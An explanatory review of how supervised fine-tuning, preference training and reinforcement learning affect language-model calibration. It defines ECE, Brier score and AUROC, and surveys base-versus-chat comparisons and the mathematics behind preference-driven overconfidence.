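# Does domain fine-tuning or preference training improve or degrade a language model's calibration?

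## Calibration, confidence and the stages of training

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a "70% chance of rain" is a good forecast only if it rains on about seven in ten of the days that get it. The same test applies to a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can answer questions. If a model answers a hundred questions at 80% confidence, about eighty of the answers should be correct. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident.

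After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before releasing it for everyday use. They may train it on specialist material such as medicine or law, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems with checkable solutions. This training usually improves the model's answers, but researchers disagree about how it affects the confidence assigned to them.

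The disagreement matters most to people who check a model's work. A lawyer with a hundred model-written citations and time to look up fifteen will look up the ones where the model seems unsure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models with 90% accuracy can differ greatly in value to someone in her position. She will find the ten bad citations if the model is less confident about them, but if it is equally confident about good and bad citations, she has to check all hundred or let some errors through.

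Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include one. So much of the evidence comes from outside researchers working on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly smaller than the models professionals use.

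### Measuring the match

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

A finite test has too few answers at any one exact confidence to measure calibration exactly. Researchers therefore sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

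*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has such a diagram for EF-8B, a model that predicts real events and states a probability with each prediction. The stated probabilities are close to right below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers at 0.75 were correct 44% of the time, and answers at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

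$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. A perfect score is zero. Because ECE is an average, a low score can hide large gaps in some bins. EF-8B's ECE is only 0.093, but at a stated confidence of 0.75 the gap between confidence and accuracy is 31 percentage points. The model's many well-calibrated low-confidence answers bring down the average, which obscures its errors at high confidence, where a busy reader would stop checking.

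The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

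A worked example helps. A model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.75. It gives the other 40 at 0.6, and 24 are right, an accuracy of exactly 0.6. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{60}{100}\,|0.75-0.9| + \tfrac{40}{100}\,|0.6-0.6| = 0.09.$$

For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 costs $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one costs $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At 0.6 the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is

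$$\frac{45(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 24(0.16) + 16(0.36)}{100} = 0.222.$$

The table compares this model with three others. Two of them give the same 100 answers with different confidences. The third picks at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence; its row shows the results expected over many questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 0.9 and 0.6 | 69% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
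| Same answers, 0.9 lowered to 0.75 | 69% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| Same answers, all at 0.69 | 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| Random guesses, all at 0.25 | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

Perfect calibration does not require skill. The random guesser is useless, but it has an ECE of zero because it is right a quarter of the time and its confidence is a quarter. A model that is right 69% of the time would also get a perfect ECE by stating 0.69 for every answer, but the lawyer would have no idea which citations to look up.

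The guesser also has the best Brier score in the table. Its answers are wrong three times in four, which makes their correctness easier to predict than that of answers that are right 69% of the time. Brier scores are therefore safest to compare on the same set of answers. This is a problem for studies of fine-tuning, which changes accuracy as well as confidence. ECE has a similar problem. If a model always reports 0.9 confidence and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 85%, its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.05 even though its confidence hasn't changed.

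In real models, two sets of confidence scores can also be similar in discrimination but differ in calibration. In the EF-8B study, the researchers fitted a probe, a small statistical model that predicts correctness from the network's internal activity. The probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, less than half that of the stated probabilities.

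One more definition does a lot of work in the arguments over training. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is one. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster reports $q$. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q = p$. Absolute error is not proper. With $p = 0.75$, an honest report of 0.75 has an expected absolute error of 0.375, while a report of 1 has 0.25, so training on absolute error would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. ECE is not proper either, as the all-0.69 model shows. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is proper, and language models minimize it when they learn to predict text.

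### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A weather forecaster announces one number. A language model offers several candidates, and researchers have to choose among them.

*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) It is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the researcher looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D. It is harder to measure for free text, partly because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers score low. Many studies correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Another problem is that the same answer can be worded in different ways, and the probability is split among them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues,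 2022) gives the example of "Washington", which shares the probability with "George Washington, the first US president".

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way round this called *P(True)*. The model proposes an answer, a further prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the researcher reads the probability the model assigns to "True". The reply is always one word, however long the proposed answer is.

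*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states when asked, as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Apart from hedges and refusals, it is the only indication of confidence that chat users see. Developers can train it directly with a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a rule under which a model whose answer has a 0.667 chance of being right gets the best expected score by writing "67%".

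*Sampled confidence* is the share of repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question. They used text-matching rules or a second model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and took the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

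These readings can differ widely. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested several on the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. ECE was 0.109 by token probability, 0.113 by P(True), 0.414 by stated percentage and 0.451 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Part of that spread arises because the researchers collected a confidence for all four options, including the wrong ones. The token probabilities of the four answer letters cannot add up to more than 1, but a model can state 80% confidence in each of the four answers.

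Measured calibration also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open chat models on four question sets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The same answers went from looking underconfident in 18 of 20 model-and-dataset combinations to looking overconfident in all 20. In eight of the 20, the change reversed whether token probability or verbalized confidence had the lower ECE. The choice of binning method, which critics of ECE often object to, barely affected this comparison.

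That result is a reason to be wary of headline findings about free-text token probabilities. It is less of a concern for the multiple-choice results that make up much of this literature, because the ECE comparison shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five models when they answered with a letter.

A deeper reason the readings diverge is that the signal inside the network that tracks correctness seems to be largely separate from the one that sets the stated number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that predict each quantity. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one direction predicted how often the model got a question right and another predicted the confidence it would state. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The correctness direction accounted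 for about 55% of the variation in accuracy on held-out questions.

When a model reasons step by step through a school arithmetic problem and answers it 50 times, its most common answer is nearly always correct but often leads the others by only a modest margin. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this makes base models underconfident on these problems when confidence is measured from the samples.

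A claim that training "ruins calibration" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure of the model's confidence changed. Most tests use token probabilities on multiple-choice exams, but most people who rely on a model read its written answers.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of how developers build a language model, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

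In pretraining, the first stage, the model is trained to predict each next token in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Two shorter rounds of the same training follow, one with more mathematics, code and question-answering, the other with more long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in behaving like an assistant. Producing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took nine.

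Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to reproduce example answers, normally with the same log loss as in pretraining, usually called cross-entropy loss in this setting.

Preference training changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

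Olmo 3 uses DPO, and many of its preference labels come from models rather than people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of that size. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. On a maths problem, for example, the model gets a fixed reward if its final answer matches the key and none otherwise. The order of stages can vary. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version called RL-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model.

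Domain fine-tuning, meaning further training on material from one field, can happen at different points in this sequence. A hospital group could continue pretraining a base model on medical journals, run SFT on exam questions with worked answers, or fine-tune a chat model that already follows instructions. The starting point strongly affects what a calibration test can show. A medical model built on a chat model has also been through preference training, so its overconfidence may not come from the medical training. A fair test compares the model with the checkpoint it started from.

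### Why next-token prediction tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes a proper scoring rule, so if a base model's answers are right only 60% of the time when it gives them 70% probability, lowering those probabilities to 60% is an easy way to reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a formal version of this link between calibration and loss, and argue that pretraining should leave few such easy improvements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything sums to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of real text. If training has reached a minimum,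 the slope is zero, so the gap is too. Kalai and colleagues note that this result covers only one threshold, so it is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE.

The argument applies only to text like the training text, which exam questions may not resemble. It also implies that a model will match what people write, including their misconceptions. A calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature*, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

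Training with a proper loss can also harm calibration when the model sees the same data many times. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier for hundreds of passes over the same pictures. Late in the run, its error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on them got worse because the network had kept raising its confidence on examples it already classified correctly. Repeated fine-tuning on a few thousand medical questions is much closer to this situation than pretraining on trillions of tokens is.

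### Four positions

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what further training does to calibration.

1. Preference training causes overconfidence: base models start out roughly calibrated, and training on preferences or other rewards pushes their confidence above their accuracy.
2. The loss can be recovered, because the model still carries usable information about when it is right, and a light correction such as temperature scaling (dividing the model's raw scores by one fitted number) brings much of the match back.
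3. Specialization itself causes overconfidence, so that a model fine-tuned on medicine or law becomes surer of its answers in that field faster than it becomes right.
4. Fine-tuning improves calibration when the objective rewards accurate confidence as well as correct answers.

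## The case that preference training makes models overconfident

Researchers run the same calibration test on a base model and on the assistant its developer made from it. The assistant usually gives better answers and is usually more overconfident about them.

The best-known example comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training (the training that follows pretraining, including RLHF). OpenAI grouped the four answer options for each question by the probability the model gave them, then plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched these frequencies, with an ECE of 0.007. After RLHF, the ECE was 0.074, roughly ten times as high.

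Both figures would probably be larger if OpenAI had counted only the answers the model chose. If a model's confidence in its chosen answers is 20 points too high, its confidence in the other three options must be 20 points too low in total, because the four probabilities add up to about 1 and exactly one option is correct. The average gap across all four options is then only 10 points. Comparing the GPT-4 figures with those from studies that score only chosen answers is therefore risky.

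RLHF made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable without making its answers worse. On the multiple-choice exams in the same report, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. RLHF also greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

But GPT-4 is a single model, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training. The charts cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier fine-tuning. Developers have also published little to compare with the charts, since the recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration figures.

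### Six open models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the comparison on six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. They also separated two changes that earlier tests had mixed together. A chat model has different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its base model, and researchers usually also prompt it through a chat template, fixed formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The team therefore tested each chat model both with its template and with the plain prompt they had given the base model.

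The table gives the ECE of each version on MMLU, computed from the token probabilities of the answer letters. The last column gives accuracy for the base model and for the chat model with its template.

| Model | Base | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat template | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
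| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

With the plain prompt, ECE rose in all six models, by 13.1 percentage points on average. The template added another 2.7 points, which means most of the increase on this test came from the changed weights. All six models also became more accurate, so their confidence rose by more than their accuracy did.

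The average hides a wide spread, from 2.2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32.2 for Gemma 3 4B, and the median rise is below 10 points. Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly mild case. Its ECE went from 0.066 to 0.118 with the plain prompt and 0.167 with the template. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme one. With its template it answered 58% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.421, which is about what it would get by putting 100% on every answer it chose. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their score as covering all four options, but figures this high fit only the chosen answers.)

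In each family, ECE rose more than twice as much in the smaller model as in the larger one. Part of the difference arises because more accurate models have less room to be overconfident. A model that is right 83% of the time can be overconfident by at most 17 points on average. Still, the pattern across these three pairs is reason for caution in applying the 13-point average to the much larger models that most professionals use.

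The result also held when the team measured confidence without using answer letters. They tried P(True), stated percentages and a verbal scale, and the chat model had a higher ECE than its base model in all 18 combinations of model and method, with or without the template. However, the base models were also bad at stating their confidence, with ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52 for stated percentages. Models do start out with calibrated probabilities and then lose that calibration, but the confidence they express in writing was much less well calibrated to begin with.

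### Confidence in a model's own answers

To explain why a chat template makes overconfidence worse, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They tested this by presenting each answer option for a question either as a reply the model had already given or as part of the user's message, then asking how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Because they used every option, three-quarters of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them.

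On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 on the verbal scale. ECE was also higher, by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. The team calls this "ownership bias". It is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was instead between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

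The pattern also held for arithmetic problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. It extends beyond small open models to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2, whose ECE on MMLU was 7.7 to 11.3 points higher for answers presented as its own.

The bias is probably real, but the two prompts differ in more than whose answer it is. For example, when asking for a percentage, one refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and their introductions differ too. Kim and Kang's results show how far small changes in the surrounding text can move a confidence score. The test also covered only chat models, so it cannot show that preference training created the bias. A base model might assign just as much confidence to its own earlier answer in a transcript.

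### Free-text answers

The multiple-choice results could have a more mundane explanation. Chat models tend to open their replies with words such as "Sure", so the probability they give to a bare letter may be a poor measure of their confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by using sampled confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems, either in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step.

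Nearly all the base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Chat models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. This strongly supports the before-and-after pattern because both the confidence measure and the questions differ from those in the MMLU tests.

Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even without further training. It made base models underconfident on maths problems, though the same models were calibrated when they had to answer at once. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected reasoning to harm calibration, because a model cannot easily predict its answer before working it out. The chat models that reasoned were underconfident on school arithmetic and overconfident on harder, mostly competition-level problems. So a chat model is not overconfident on everything, and comparing a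 chat model that reasons with a base model that doesn't mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of further training.

A reasoning model's calibration also depends on when it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares models with different kinds of post-training before, during and after their reasoning. The SFT model's confidence was especially useful partway through reasoning, for deciding when to stop, but less useful for choosing among finished answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. A single ECE for the final answer would not show these differences.

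ECE is also a poor measure of the most harmful errors, wrong answers given with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The chat models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as their base models. The errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

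Asking again does little to catch such errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers from the chat version of Mistral 7B for the questions it had confidently got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer about 68% of the time.

Prompt format mattered much more here than on MMLU. The table shows the number of confident errors for three models, first as base models, then as chat models with their template, and then as chat models with the base model's prompt. The last column shows the share of the increase that disappeared when the template was removed.

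| Model | Base | Chat template | Base model's prompt | Share of increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only for Mistral 7B, and only narrowly. For the other two models, most of the extra errors disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt. The weights still matter, since all three chat models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base models on the same prompt. But anyone who compares a chat model in its usual format with a base model in a plain format will attribute some of the format's effect to training.

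### Which stage does the damage?

These comparisons of base and final models can't show that preference training in particular causes overconfidence, because they measure the combined effect of SFT, preference training and any RLVR. Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to separate the effects of these stages, and only a few developers publish them.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested one such lineage, built on Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was much worse. This is the cleanest evidence that preference training makes models overconfident. Unlike SFT, DPO does not train the model's answer probabilities with a proper scoring rule, so calibration worsened at the stage where theory predicts it would. However, the test covered only one small model and one set of preference data.

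Huang and colleagues followed a different model, Tulu 3 8B, through four stages. The Allen Institute for AI built this chat model on Llama 3.1 8B. Its average answer length hardly changes from stage to stage, which makes the confidence scores easier to compare. The table shows how many of its answers reached a confidence of 0.95 and how many of those were wrong.

| Checkpoint | Share of answers at 0.95 or above | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among them |
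|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 28% | 852 | 13% |

If a model is well calibrated, no more than one in twenty of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence should be wrong. The base model met that standard, but more than one in eight of the finished model's answers at that confidence were wrong. The number of confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but the error rate is a better measure of the change because about four times as many answers reached 95% confidence. Most of the additional answers were correct.

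SFT did about as much of this damage as DPO. It raised the error rate among confident answers by about four points, while DPO added between three and four and RLVR added about two. This is evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it is consistent with the theory, because SFT rewards accurate probabilities only on text like its own examples. A model can fit a large collection of instructions and example answers very well and still become overconfident on obscure trivia.

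The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Huang and colleagues give three different counts (23, 38 and 63) of confident errors for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions. The chat models are less accurate than the base models in one of their tables and more accurate in another. Confident errors increase after post-training in every version of the figures, but an exact multiple for the increase would be hard to defend.

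The same team also tested a Mistral 7B lineage, where DPO seems to have contributed much more to overconfidence. Confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the SFT model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording pulled its average token probability below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold at 0.80, it had slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. Wording cannot explain the jump after DPO in the same way, because the DPO model gave its answers higher probabilities than the SFT model did, even though they were about three times as long.

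Two teams found that DPO caused most of the visible harm to calibration in models built on Mistral 7B, while in Tulu 3 the harm came from both SFT and DPO. The amount of harm from SFT may depend on the content of the training examples, which differed greatly between the two lineages. Tulu 3's SFT mix has about 940,000 examples from many sources, and the Mistral model that Huang and colleagues tested was trained on 200,000 chats.

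Comparing a model's published checkpoints has another limitation. Each training stage uses different data as well as a different objective, so a clear jump after DPO could come from the preference pairs rather than from how DPO uses them. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) addressed this in *Know When You're Wrong* by holding the data fixed. They trained three copies of one chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 1,600 steps each, using SFT for one, DPO for another, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for the third. They then tested each copy on seven benchmarks. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

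| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell in all three copies of the model that Xie and colleagues tested, including the one trained on preferences, so their abstract overstates the harm when it says that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Most of the improvement under GRPO and DPO came from higher accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points under GRPO and 3.1 under DPO, while ECE fell by 2.8 and 4.6 points. Discrimination did worsen under DPO, but only slightly on average. The largest drop was on school arithmetic, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

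The experiment shows that the objective matters, since the same data led to an ECE of 0.034 with SFT and 0.117 with DPO. But it provides little evidence about how models become overconfident in the first place. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident before the experiment began, so DPO had little calibration left to damage. SFT also had an advantage because the training data included examples in which the model judged its own answers, and SFT's log loss rewarded accurate probabilities on the same kind of question later used to measure confidence.

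A better test would start from a calibrated base model or SFT checkpoint and train one copy with DPO and another with more SFT on the same data. Until someone runs this test on several models, the evidence supports the broader claim that post-training as a whole tends to make models overconfident, and that preference training is one of the causes.

Even the broader claim has exceptions, and some studies exclude them by design. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 for four models after RLHF or DPO, on a mix of general, medical and science questions. We can't treat these figures as typical, because the team chose the models partly for their poor calibration, to give a remedy a hard test. They left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests, and used a version of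 Tulu 3 8B, which had an ECE of 0.195.

Xiao and colleagues also found it unclear which stage of training the official Llama model represents, so it is a weak counterexample on its own. Llama 3.1 70B is a stronger one. In the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, its chat version answered 79% correctly with the plain prompt, nearly five points more than the base model, and its ECE was only 2.2 points higher. Post-training can evidently improve a model's accuracy a good deal without making its calibration much worse.

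## Why training on rewards raises confidence

Training on rewards usually makes models more overconfident, but a good explanation also has to cover exceptions such as Llama 3.1 70B. RLHF is the easiest place to start because its objective has an exact solution, which shows how a slight preference for one answer can turn into near-certainty.

### How a small reward becomes a large change in probability

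In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the version that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

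*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best possible policy (the trained model's distribution over answers) in a few steps. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The bottom of the fraction does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a proper distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. The objective is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, which is smallest when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

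$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When we compare two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the odds between them change by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.70 and the only alternative 0.30. The first answer's reward is higher by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Training multiplies the first answer's odds by $e^{0.1/0.05} = 7.39$, from $0.70/0.30 = 2.33$ to 17.2, which raises its probability to about 0.945. If the model was right on 70% of such questions before training and still gives the same answers, it has gone from perfectly calibrated to overconfident by 24.5 points.

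A reward gap of 0.1 is tiny. Developers usually fit reward models so that the gap between two answers' rewards, $\Delta r$, predicts how often people prefer one to the other, through the formula $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$. A gap of 0.1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On this view, multiplying the odds by 7.39 is justified if the reward comes from a judge who picks the right answer 88% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The new confidence of 0.945 would then be calibrated, but a worse judge would leave the model overconfident.

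A perfect judge would make the model underconfident. On the 70% of questions where the model's top answer was right, its confidence in that answer would rise to 94.5%. On the other 30%, the correct answer would become its top answer, with 76% confidence. The model would then be right every time, but with an average confidence of 89%.

So the formula doesn't always produce overconfidence, but it does when the reward is a less reliable guide to the truth than $\beta$ implies. Human preferences are often less reliable than that. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% among the people who label preference data and the researchers who employ them.

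### Preference collapse

The same formula predicts that a model will favour popular answers more strongly than people do. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, the optimal policy under RLHF or DPO gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so $p$ is raised to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both the same probability, a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the popular answer 99.9999% of the time.

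Xiao, Li and colleagues called the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They showed that it can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model. At $\beta = 1$, the exponent does not distort people's preferences, but the reference model's preferences still affect the result. If people favour an answer by 70 to 30 and the reference model already favoured it by the same margin, the two odds multiply and the trained model favours it by about 84 to 16.

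Researchers disagree about which part of the objective raises confidence. Slocum and colleagues attribute the effect to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximization and describes the penalty as only counteracting it. The second account better explains the direction of the effect, because without a penalty the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if people prefer it by only 51 to 49. The penalty reduces this effect, but not enough at its usual strength, and it pulls the model towards its behavior before reward training when the target should be what people prefer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, add that a better training algorithm would not help, because the collapsed policy is the one the objective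 specifies.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from preferences to calibration on factual questions. They propose that collapse carries over to exam questions, so that a model that has learned to put most of its probability on one of two chat replies also puts most of it on one of four answer letters, whether or not that answer is right. This is plausible, but the formula does not prove it. The formula describes only how a sufficiently flexible model would behave on its training prompts if training ran until it converged. In practice, training stops well before then, and few preference datasets consist of bare answer letters.

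The best support for the standard objective being part of the cause comes from changing it. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two separately weighted terms, one that rewards varied answers and one that rewards closeness to the reference model. When they gave variety more weight, the trained model's token probabilities were better calibrated on multiple-choice benchmarks.

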